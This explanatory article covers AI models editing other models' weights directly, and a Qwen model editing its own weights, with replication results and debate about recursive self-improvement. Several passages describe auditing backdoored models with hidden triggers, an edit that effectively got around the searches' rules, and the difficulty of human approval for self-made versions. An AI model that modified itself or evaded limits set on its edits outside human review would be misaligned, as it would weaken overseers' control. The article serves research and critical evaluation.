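In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post of 2 November 2026, the MIT researchers Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, write and repair small neural networks by working directly on their weights. Skianis and Likas used their method later that month to write word-pair tasks into a model's weights. The post's largest claim was that Astra had repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, which seldom finished an answer because it kept repeating itself. Astra changed 131,072 of the smaller model's weights, about 0.016%, and that model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

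The repairs to lists and coloured objects needed the right answer to every prompt, but Astra's edit did not, because it was one fixed change to the weights, made before the test. The later studies therefore focused mostly on other questions: what the edit had changed, how often such a search succeeds, and whether ordinary training would have done as well.

### Working on weights without gradients

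In most of the experiments, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra small networks that play games or draw shapes. In one, Astra received the weights of a simulated car's controller as rows of numbers. The car always drove into a ramp and stalled. Astra rewrote 3.5% of the controller's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In another experiment, Astra wrote a complete network for the game Breakout without running it. That network scored 517, while one the researchers had trained scored 25. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes the full set of experiments.

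*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) contrasts weight-space programming with ROME, which also writes into weights directly but uses gradient descent to find the value it writes. The paper also distinguishes the method from "fast weight programmers", a 1992 idea in which one trained network outputs the weights of another. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model chooses what to write, and nobody trains either model for the purpose.

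Qwen3.5-0.8B is far too large to print in a prompt, so Astra worked in a Python session that held the weights. It was allowed 50 forward passes to see how the model behaved. A forward pass normally means one run of the network, which yields one token, but here it meant a whole batch of answers to practice problems. Kundu puts the average batch at 64 problems, so 50 passes could cover about 3,200. The problems came from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

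### A model that says "Wait" until it runs out of tokens

In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning, closes it with a special marker and then gives its answer. The researchers allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, and the unedited model reached that limit on 93% of the MATH-500 problems.

Kundu found that 89.7% of the same model's answers ended in a loop. He counted an answer as looping if its last 200 characters occurred at least three times in its final 20,000, or if one repeated phrase filled a quarter of that stretch. Nearly all the loops in the practice problems repeated sentences beginning with "Wait". Every answer that finished was correct, so the model's score was the share of problems on which it stopped.

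The severity of the fault depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the likeliest tokens when it draws one at random. In Kundu's first check, the model scored 7.8% on MATH-500 at a temperature of 0.6, which the MIT researchers used. It scored 19.6% at 1.0, because more randomness makes it harder to stay in an exact loop.

### What Astra changed

Astra traced the looping to a direction u in the residual stream that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write to. In each layer, Astra edited 64 columns of the MLP's output matrix, which changed what 64 units write to the stream. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covered 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights.

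Accounts of the edit usually describe it as subtracting the direction. Syed compared the published weights with the original ones and found something stronger. On the chosen columns, the change in each layer is

```
W  →  W − 6·u uᵀW
```

At this strength, the 64 units write five times as much along u as before, but in the opposite direction. The two layers' directions lie along nearly the same line, with a cosine of 0.85, ignoring sign.

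Syed also checked whether this signal is related to looping. In the unedited model, the chosen units wrote 56% more along u at layer 15 during loops than during finished reasoning, and 42% more at layer 19. This supports Astra's diagnosis, although looping could also have caused the increase.

Removing the signal from the 64 chosen columns may not be enough, because many other parts of the model may write along the same direction. Suppose that during a loop those other parts contribute 6 units and the columns contribute 1. Deleting the columns' share leaves 6 of the original 7 units, while multiplying it by −5 leaves 1. Syed's measurements fit this explanation. During loops, the cosine between the residual stream and u fell from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19, so the edit cancelled most of the signal without reversing it overall.

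Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra smaller budgets, and tested each edit on GSM8K and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions:

| Forward passes | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| 25 | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

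Each row of this table is a single search, and later work found that searches with equal budgets can produce very different results, so the apparent threshold between 25 and 50 passes may not be real.

### An obstacle removed, or a skill added?

For comparison, the MIT researchers asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Only 8.5% of its answers reached the token limit. Its MATH-500 score was 6.8% before editing and 7.0%, 7.6%, 7.7% and 7.0% after edits with 5, 10, 25 and 50 passes, respectively. The largest gain, 0.9 points, could easily be chance, because the 95% interval in Kundu's repetition of this test extended about one point either side of the difference.

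Gemma and the unedited Qwen started with almost the same score, but Qwen could solve many problems and didn't finish its answers, while Gemma finished its answers and got them wrong. Takehi and colleagues concluded that Gemma's ordinary arithmetic and algebra errors had no single local cause that an edit could correct, as the technology site iXBT reported in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026).

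Astra failed to improve Gemma, a model with no obvious fault, but this doesn't show that the Qwen edit added no skill. Gemma is much smaller than Qwen and comes from another company.

The unedited Qwen model provides better evidence that the ability to solve these problems was already there. With thinking mode off, which is the default, it scored 41.0% on MATH-500 in Syed's tests. Switching thinking off therefore achieves most of the improvement from 7.9% to 48.1% without changing any weights. With thinking off, the model with Astra's edit scored 37.2%, so the edit brought no improvement where there was no loop to break, and may have done slight harm (p = 0.07).

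In Syed's own run of Astra's published weights, 52.1% of answers were both finished and correct, 11.1 points above 41.0%. A model that reasons at length without getting stuck should beat the same model answering directly, since thinking mode is meant to improve answers. So the margin doesn't require a new skill either, though nobody has ruled one out.

### The log of one search

Hu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory repeated the procedure with Astra as the editor and published every request from one of their searches. These requests give a good idea of what such a diagnosis involves.

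Astra first had the model answer 128 practice problems. It got 19 right, and 111 answers hit the token limit. Astra then spent two passes looking for the parts of the model involved in the looping, though a formatting error spoilt the first. Over the next several passes, it tested changes on a fixed set of 48 problems with a lower limit of 8,192 tokens. The unedited model got 6 of these right. Halving the output of an attention head in layer 15 gave 9 right answers, and disabling 24 MLP units that seemed sensitive to repetition gave 10. Silencing a head in layer 23, the last layer, gave 5, and redirecting one unit in that layer gave 1.

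The eighth change tried another unit in that layer, number 507, and a direction built from words:

```
u           =  average output vector of "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe", "Perhaps"
               −  average output vector of "Therefore", "Thus", "So", "Now", ...
column 507  →  column 507 − α·u          (u scaled to length one)
```

The model scores a word as the next token by comparing the word's output vector with the residual stream. Whenever unit 507 is positively active, the edit therefore lowers the scores of words that express doubt and raises the scores of words that move an argument forward. The model got 18 right with α = 0.5 and 20 right with α = 1.

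Astra then tested the edit at several strengths (α), using the full token limit. The model solved 7 of 48 problems with no edit, 22 at α = 0.5, 25 at 0.75, 28 at 1, 21 at 1.5 and 18 at 2. A smooth rise and fall like this is less likely to be luck than a single good score.

On the 8,192-token test, the chosen edit scored 20. Among the controls, an edit in the reverse direction scored 0, and one in a random direction of the same length scored 10. The random edit did slightly better than no edit, a difference that could be due to chance, but much worse than the chosen edit. This is a weak control because it used only one random direction, though it is more than many such studies have. Switching unit 507 off gave a score of 4, about the same as leaving it alone.

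If unit 507 had been causing the loops, disabling it should have helped, but it did not. Astra seems instead to have used the unit as a convenient place from which to send a new signal. Makelov and colleagues described similar edits, which work through a pathway the model does not normally use for the task. Astra's instructions asked for edits based on an understanding of the network. This edit does rest on a correct observation, that the model expresses too much self-doubt, but it counteracts the loops without correcting whatever starts them.

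On 1,152 fresh practice problems, the edit raised the model's score from 10.9% to 42.0%, fixing 377 answers and breaking 19. On MATH-500, the score rose by 29.45 points. Both gains are well below the 43.75 points that Astra had seen at α = 1 on its 48 problems, as usually happens after choosing the best of several attempts. According to the log, Astra's comparison of useless doubts with useful reasoning also showed that the edit was not fully selective. On 64 problems from AIME, a much harder competition, the model scored zero both before and after the edit.

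### How much the outcome depends on the search

Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches, three of them for mathematics on the small Qwen model. The edits found by these three raised its MATH-500 score by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. All three edits changed the same matrix in the last layer, and each in some way made the model less likely to write "Wait".

The weak search was at a disadvantage because its instructions told Astra to concentrate on loops for the first 46 requests, before the researchers widened the goal to correct answers in general. This makes the three searches less like repeated trials of the same experiment. The weak edit may also have been too small. Both of the later searches added a rank-one matrix that would have changed nearly all 3.67 million entries, but models store weights at limited precision, so a small enough change rounds back to the old value. About 28% of the entries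 changed in the weak edit, against 54% in the strong one, which suggests that the weak edit's changes were smaller. It also shows that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of an edit's size.

The other searches covered science questions, medicine, general knowledge, following instructions and programming, on the same small model and on the nine-billion-weight Qwen3.5-9B. Astra was allowed to leave a model unchanged, and did so in six of the 16 searches. The larger model's mathematics edit gained almost 30 points in development, but the gain disappeared on the test, MATH-500. The unedited model had solved only 54.69% of the practice batch, though it solved nearly all of the test. Astra chose its own practice problems and token limits, so the batch may have been unusually hard or the limit unusually tight, and an edit that fixed either problem would not help on MATH-500.

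Edits that helped often did so by letting the model finish its answers. Astra's mathematics edit raised the small model's score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, to 21.48%, higher than the 18.49% it scored with the edit Astra made for SciBench. On the larger model, one instruction-following edit multiplied a single column by −32. In practice tests, it cut truncated answers from 58 to 2 out of 1,920 and raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

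An edit can help the model finish more answers without making more of them correct. In a search on medical questions, a candidate edit reduced truncated answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers also fell, from 1,376 to 1,356, so Astra kept the original weights. In programming, the small model's score rose from 11.11% to 50.00% in development, where it received correct code for the earlier steps of each problem. On the test, it had to write every step itself, and it solved none of the 65 problems before or after the edit.

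### Claude's repair at the output

Kundu gave the same job to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He set his grading rules in advance, under which a gain of 20 points with the full budget would count as a successful replication. The prompt didn't mention loops or Astra's solution. Claude may have had an advantage, because each practice run also returned average activations for every layer, and it is unclear whether Astra had these.

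| Claude's forward passes | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| 25 | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

Claude did better with 10 passes than Astra had with 50. This is evidence against the idea that the repair needs a large budget, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two models, because there was again only one search per budget.

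Claude also found a different repair. It left the loop signal in the middle layers alone and worked almost entirely at the output. First it shrank the model's final normalisation, the step that sets the scale of the residual stream before the model scores each token. This multiplies every score by a constant s, which has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the temperature from T to T/s:

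```
exp(s·score / T)  =  exp(score / (T/s))
```

If one token's score is 3 higher than another's, a temperature of 0.6 makes it 148 times as likely. With s = 0.6, it is only 20 times as likely, the same as at a temperature of 1.0. Claude understood this effect and described the change in these terms. In the searches with 25 and 50 passes, it then scaled down the output vectors for "Wait" and scaled up the one for the marker that ends the reasoning.

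Anyone running a model can change its temperature without editing the weights, so Kundu measured how much of the gain came from the temperature change alone. It raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the full improvement. It accounted for roughly half of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of it on IFEval, where the changes to "Wait" and the end marker added no measurable improvement.

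The two parts of the edit also affect the text differently. The temperature change alone reduced looping from 89.7% of answers to 27.7% or 54.4%, depending on its strength, but more than three-quarters of answers still ran out of tokens because the model often rambled instead of repeating itself. With the complete edits, at most 7.1% of answers looped, although about a third still ran out of tokens.

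Hu and colleagues' rules for their searches would have prohibited Claude's edit. These rules barred changes to the final normalisation and the output vectors, as well as any change that only made the model's choices sharper or flatter. Astra's change to column 507 in effect got around the first limit, because it lowered the score for "Wait" from inside the last layer.

Kundu also repeated the Gemma test. Claude's edit changed the score from 9.2% to 8.3%, which could be chance, so neither editor has improved a model that doesn't loop.

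### A trained edit of 1,398 weights

Syed's comparison with ordinary training also covered the looping. He had the model answer training problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers, rewrote them in the thinking format, and used them to train his edit of 1,398 weights. Most of these weights are in nearly constant channels of the first three layers, where they act much like a fixed vector added to the residual stream. Fifty examples were enough, and as few as 140 weights gave 39.0% in his tests with a 4,096-token limit.

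Which edit is better depends on how long the model may think. Syed ran both under the MIT researchers' settings and counted only answers that were finished and correct:

| Edit | 4,096-token limit | 32,768-token limit | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's, 131,072 weights | 6.7% | 52.1% | 21,966 |
| Trained, 1,398 weights | 39.5% | 45.7% | 6,861 |

The trained edit does better at every token limit up to 16,384, and Astra's edit overtakes it somewhere above that. Astra's edit lets the model reason for too long, so the model finishes reasoning on only 67.8% of problems, though it gets 76.8% of those right. With the trained edit, the model finishes on 87.6% of problems but gets only 52.2% of those right, because the edit rushes its reasoning.

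This suggested combining them, so Syed added a larger trained edit, of 139,750 weights, to Astra's. At full strength, the trained edit cut the reasoning too short and the model scored 49.7%. At half strength, the model scored 62.2%, ten points more than with Astra's edit alone, and used about half the tokens. Syed chose the strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so 62.2% is slightly too high. But the benefit of combining the edits is probably real, because the model still scored 59.8% with the trained edit at quarter strength, and it scored only 46.7% with the half-strength trained edit alone.

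With a large budget, Astra's edit reached a score that Syed's training did not. But the comparison shows that fixing the fault did not require a frontier model. Syed's training took minutes, while Astra's session took 20 hours.

### Several cures for one fault

There are now at least four distinct repairs of the same model, all tested on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

| Repair | Where it acts | What it does | Score |
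|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's original edit | MLPs of layers 15 and 19 | Reverses a signal that grows during loops | 48.1% |
| Astra's single column | Last layer | Favours "Therefore" over "Wait" | 37.8% |
| Claude's edit, 50 passes | Output | Raises temperature, lowers "Wait", favours stopping | 58.1% |
| Trained edit, 1,398 weights | Mostly layers 0 to 2 | Adds a nearly constant push towards finishing | 45.7% |

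The scores aren't strictly comparable because the studies count unfinished answers differently. Syed's own run of Astra's original edit, for example, scored 52.1% or 55.7%, depending on the rule. But the table does show that an edit near the start, in the middle or at the end of the model can stop the loops. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that ROME could change facts by editing layers where tracing had not located them. A successful repair in layers 15 and 19 is therefore weak evidence that the fault lies there. Syed's finding that the edited signal grows during loops is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the signal starts them.

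Looping was a single behaviour that ruined nine answers in ten, so any reasonably well-aimed push away from it raised the score. Few faults are like that. Wrong arithmetic, for example, has many causes, and a push that helps with one problem may hurt another. The method may work mainly on faults like looping, which would explain the small gains on the nine-billion-weight model and the failures on Gemma.

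### Disagreement over what the result means

In the three days after the post appeared, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London checked the MIT claims. They reproduced much of the work on small networks but did not rerun the Qwen repair (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that the group had invented, so it was not reproducing a memorized network.

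They concluded that Astra devises a strategy that could be written as a program, then translates it into weights. Astra does much worse when a task has no such program. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were 49.6% accurate, compared with 82.0% for matching each image to the closest average picture of a digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape. Kundu saw a similar pattern in Claude's repairs of game controllers, all of which replaced the learned behaviour with a textbook solution.

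For AI safety, the most interesting possibility in the MIT post is that one model could audit another by reading its weights, without the risk of running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of small language models, training one model in each pair to produce gibberish in response to a certain keyword. Astra picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning had lasted throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it had come only at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing. In a harder test, with small add-on weights that contained a hidden trigger for malicious links or refusals, it did no better than chance. It never identified a trigger or described what the poisoned model would do, both of which an auditor would need to know.

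Critics responded within days, and Goworek and colleagues collect their objections. Matthew Honnibal called the post misleading, partly because it used "natively" reading weights to describe very different things. He said that every experiment on a language model relied on Python, and that the Qwen repair also relied on running the model. Curtis Pyke pointed out that the mathematics gain came from stopping loops and shrank sharply under other sampling settings, which Kundu's and Syed's measurements support. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, liked the work but thought it showed a model that is surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research, not "anything spooky".

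Nanda's description fits the Qwen repair well. Astra compared failures with successes, looked for components that differed, tried changes at several strengths and tested the best on new problems, roughly as a human researcher would. It seems to me the more important finding is that a commercial model can do this unaided in under a day, which holds whether or not the edit beats fine-tuning. Goworek and colleagues similarly argue that such agents could take over the repetitive inspection work in interpretability, which now produces more material than anyone can read.

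Goworek and colleagues are more sceptical about recursive self-improvement, in which models would make themselves more capable by editing their own weights. They expect the cost of running a frontier model as the editor to be a serious obstacle. The MIT post raised the possibility but did not test it.

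## A model that edits its own weights

Two weeks after the MIT post, Fan and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-27B had improved itself by editing its own weights, without gradient training or a stronger model's help. Qwen3.5-27B is about 30 times the size of the model Astra repaired, but anyone can download it, and a session takes hours on one graphics processor. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In a separate experiment, the model repaired a copy of itself the researchers had damaged.

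### One session

At the start of a session, Qwen receives its own graded answers to 256 practice problems, from a set of 3,000 that come with the right answers. On each turn it replies with either Python code or a request for a forward pass. The code can read the weights and save changed versions, but the Python session blocks anything that uses gradients. As in the MIT experiments, a forward pass means a whole batch of runs. One pass can run the edited and unedited models on the same problems, or return the model's internal vectors for texts that Qwen chooses. Qwen can use up to 20 passes before it submits or withdraws its edit.

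The model that writes the code keeps its original weights. It edits only a second copy, which runs the tests, so no edit affects how the first model reasons about the next one.

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen a good deal of help through their framework, although they look forward to models that upgrade themselves without a special one. They instructed it to start with wrong and unfinished answers, find the components behind the failure, try changes at several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helped on fresh problems. They also supplied a ready-made function for the formula W − a·uuᵀW. Qwen still chose which answers to compare, which layers to edit and how strongly. They barred it from changing the final normalisation and the output layer, which ruled out the repair that Claude had found for the smaller model.

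### The paired test

In a paired test, the original and edited models answer m problems n times each. Let g be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

```
d_i    =  average over the n answers of  ( g_edited − g_original )   for problem i
gain   =  average of d_i over the m problems
error  =  (standard deviation of the d_i) / √m
```

Here is an example with four problems and two answers to each:

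| Problem | Original | Edited | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 right | 2 right | 0 |
| B | 1 right | 2 right | 0.5 |
| C | 0 right | 1 right | 0.5 |
| D | 0 right | 0 right | 0 |

The gain is 0.25, or 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 14 points. For their final evaluation, Fan and colleagues used a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each d and counts how often the average is at least as high as the real one. In the example, only the signs of B and C affect the average. One of their four combinations gives 0.25 or more, so p = 0.25, and the improvement could easily be luck.

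Averaging within each problem first matters because answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The final evaluation used 490 held-out problems with eight answers each. Treating all 3,920 answers as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

### Attempts at self-improvement

Under the first protocol, Qwen withdrew its edit in one session and submitted one in the next, when a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer allowed more tests. Before any edit in that second session, 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. Qwen compared its internal vectors for finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers, but edits there mostly made the model worse. Qwen then tried layer 8. It took the direction from the average vector for 20 finished answers to the average for 20 unfinished ones, and removed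 5% of that direction from the two matrices through which the layer writes to the residual stream.

Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on the 39 practice problems that Qwen used to test this edit. On the held-out problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3% (p = 0.038).

The second protocol added a check. Before Qwen decided whether to submit, the framework tested the edit on 256 reserved practice problems and reported the result. Fan and colleagues ran eight sessions, which differed only in their random seed:

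| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Held-out gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 3.0 to the time-step bias of 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Reverses one direction in the last layer | 6.6 | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Adds 0.5 to the time-step bias of 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |
| 5 and 6 | Change how fast some layers forget; withdrawn | 0.2 each | – |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |

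The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. But the check did not reliably predict the size of a gain, since sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check and very different results on the held-out problems. The check used the shorter token limit, and its standard error was more than a point.

Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, also points out that the gains do not stack. The paper's abstract nonetheless claims that the model "keeps getting better" because its accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. The three submitted edits happened to arrive in order from worst to best, which three unrelated results would do one time in six. If sessions 2 and 8 had been swapped, replacing the old edit with the new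 one would have lowered accuracy. Another version of the abstract by Fan and colleagues more accurately describes each edit as "replacing the last".

### More finished answers, equally accurate

Both successful edits let the model finish more of its answers within the limit. Dividing the share of correct answers by the share that finished shows how much of the gain this explains:

| Version | Ran out of tokens | Correct | Correct among finished |
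|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

The accuracy of finished answers hardly changed, so essentially all of the gain came from the model finishing more often. The same was true of the edit to layer 8, which produced a net 42 extra correct answers out of 3,920. Of these, 41 came from answers that had previously run out of tokens.

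This makes the token limit important. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of its unfinished answers were just long, and some would probably have been correct with more tokens. The edits could still be useful because they save those tokens. But an evaluation at 32,768 tokens, the limit in the MIT experiments, would show how much of the 6.6 points remains.

The best edit is also the least specific. In 48 of Qwen's 64 layers, linear attention replaces the usual comparison with every earlier token. Each of these layers keeps a running summary of the text, which fades at every token by a factor of

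```
exp( −A · ln(1 + e^(z + b)) )
```

Here z depends on the current token, A is a learned rate and b is the time-step bias. Adding 0.5 to b multiplies the exponent by up to 1.65, so a layer that would have kept 37% of some information after 100 tokens might now keep only 19%. Qwen's explanation is that faster forgetting keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. The held-out result supports the edit but not necessarily this explanation. A more direct test would be to measure whether the original layers retain old information for longer in unfinished answers than in finished ones.

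### The smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller Qwen3.5 models:

| Model | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | No edit |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrew its edits |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | Submitted an edit; accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27B, first session | 25% | 5 | Withdrew its edit |
| 27B, second session | 12% | 15 | Submitted an edit; accuracy rose by 1.1 points |

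The 2B model wrote that it was a text model without weights it could edit. The 4B model's edits reduced its score to zero in all 17 tests, but it kept adding more until it had changed 240 sets of weights. It withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model mostly added random noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that turned its answers into garbled text.

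These failures came mostly from poor experimental method. The 27B model measured a difference before choosing an edit and dropped edits that did badly, and Fan and colleagues say that scale adds "the experiment around the edit" more than the edit itself. A small model might therefore do much better with a fixed testing procedure.

The claim that self-editing "emerges with scale" has little support so far, since it rests on one model family and one complete session for each smaller model. The 27B model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the smaller models, and succeeded only when each test used fewer resources, so it could run more tests. It later had eight more sessions with the extra check, five of which produced nothing. Some of the difference between sizes may come from these additional chances.

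### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail to improve an undamaged model because no suitable edit exists. Fan and colleagues therefore also damaged a copy of the 27B model in a known place, overwriting eight rows of layer 30's MLP output matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. They told Qwen only that some of the values were corrupt.

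An undamaged model repaired a damaged copy of itself, so the abstract's comparison with a broken robot that fixes itself is misleading. The Python session did not block access to the original weights on disk, but the researchers checked the code runs and found that none had opened them.

For each output matrix it checked, Qwen divided the largest weight by the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 elsewhere. Qwen then capped every weight at 15 times the median, both in that matrix and in 19 others that did not need it. The repair carried over to images, although Qwen had tested it only on text:

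| Test | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text mathematics | 58.5% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| MathVista | 86.0% | 3.0% | 67.0% |
| MathVerse | 76.0% | 0.0% | 55.0% |
| MMStar | 73.0% | 4.0% | 60.0% |
| HallusionBench | 89.0% | 14.0% | 69.0% |
| POPE | 89.0% | 23.0% | 81.0% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 (clicking on a screen) | 93.0% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| All six image tests | 84.3% | 7.3% | 70.2% |

Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0% on text. Qwen found that matrix but also changed 19 undamaged ones, which lowered the result by 22 points.

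The repaired rows contain the same noise, made smaller, although Fan and colleagues describe them as containing values of the model's own. About 96% of the noise values exceeded the cap in magnitude, so they were reduced to the cap and kept their sign. The cap is around 10 times the matrix's usual spread. In the researchers' earlier tests of how much damage to do, noise at 20 times the spread left accuracy at 70.8%, compared with 69.8% for the original model on the same easy problems. Random numbers in these rows evidently do little harm unless they are enormous, so almost any method of shrinking them should have worked.

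A short script might therefore do as well. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a script that set unusually large rows to zero recovered 94–100% of the accuracy that vision models had lost to the same kind of damage. Li and colleagues caution that this does not show a script would reproduce Qwen's repair, only that someone should make the comparison. An agent did better on five kinds of fault that their scripts did not cover. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired all 15 models, while a script written after they had seen Claude's earlier solutions repaired 4.

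Planted damage can also leave clues that a real fault would not. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) had GPT-6 Astra repair models whose damaged weights used more digits of precision than the healthy ones. Astra's edits raised one model's accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the level of the undamaged model. After Aluguvelly rounded away the extra digits, the damaged model gave the same answers as before, but Astra's edits raised accuracy only to 38.8%. Qwen's damaged matrix lacked this clue because it used the same number format as the rest of the model, but the size of the noise was an even plainer clue.

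Huge values can occur in practice, since one flipped bit can make a stored number enormous. But a harder test would use damage that keeps values within their usual range. When Aluguvelly swapped rows or columns of a matrix, Astra did not find the fault unaided.

### What approval would have to cover

Fan and colleagues want someone to evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as task performance, and want each version "confirmed by a person before it is used". The Rio Times notes that their own paper measures only accuracy and whether answers finish, and that the word "safety" appears only in its conclusion.

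The held-out problems for the self-improvement edits were all mathematics, and the image tests covered only the repair. If the edit from session 8 makes the model forget earlier text sooner, the damage is most likely to appear in long documents or conversations, where a detail from the beginning matters much later. Most mathematics problems are only a few sentences long, so they would not reveal it. They also would not reveal a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests, because they contain no such requests.

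*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) recommends publishing results on retained behaviour alongside the repair. Von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026) build a similar requirement into their benchmark, *IWIBench*, in which one model edits another to carry out one of ten kinds of change. A validator then compares the result with the unedited model to see whether other abilities have suffered. Such tests would better inform a person deciding whether to approve an edit.

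Reading an edit also helps. Qwen wrote each one as a short program, which a reviewer can inspect and undo. Adding 0.5 to one kind of bias throughout the model leaves little room for a hidden trigger, whereas the 4B model's changes to 240 sets of weights could have hidden almost anything. But the edits are only partly like software commits, because a reviewer can understand exactly what the program does to the numbers and still not be able to tell from it how the model will behave.

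Requiring approval would also be hard to combine with the uses Fan and colleagues imagine, such as robots that rewrite themselves between tasks and models that repair themselves when a user tells them what went wrong. If every new version needed a safety evaluation and a person's agreement, these edits would be slow and costly. Without such review, a company would be running a model whose current version nobody had evaluated.

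### A step towards recursive self-improvement?

Fan and colleagues call self-editing a "necessary step" towards recursive self-improvement, where each improvement makes a system better at producing the next. Their strongest evidence is that one open model carried out the whole cycle of diagnosis, editing, testing and rejection. It ran on ordinary hardware, which weakens the objection that a frontier model would cost too much to run as the editor. They also expect stronger models to be better at self-editing, and say an improved model could edit itself again.

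That last part would make the process recursive, and they list it as future work. No edited model has yet edited itself. The successful edits also did not clearly make Qwen better at finding faults, which is the skill that recursion needs. They made it finish more mathematics answers, which might help it a little as an editor if it also finished more of its own analyses. Even if Qwen finished every answer, and finished answers stayed 86% accurate, it would score only 86%. The maximum is probably lower, because the problems that use up the limit tend to be harder.

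A model can improve itself without editing its weights directly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data and settings, then fine-tuned it with them. A model able to run experiments on its own weights could also run its own training, and Syed's comparison on the smaller Qwen suggests that training can be much faster than direct editing. Self-editing would matter more for recursive self-improvement if it could correct faults that training cannot.

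Qwen may also depend on research that people have already done. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier human-led experiments of the same kind. Several of Qwen's edits weakened or reversed a direction, a technique that researchers had published well before and that the framework supplied as a function. Its change to the time-step biases is better evidence of independence, since the idea didn't come from any of the supplied functions.

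The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. A replication could include the missing recursive step and test whether a self-edited model is a better editor than the model it came from, for which there is no evidence yet. Researchers would let the model from session 8 edit itself and compare its success rate with that of the original, which produced a significant gain in two of eight sessions. Detecting a rise in the success rate from a quarter to a half would take nearly 60 sessions with each model, or about 350 hours of computing in total at three hours a session.
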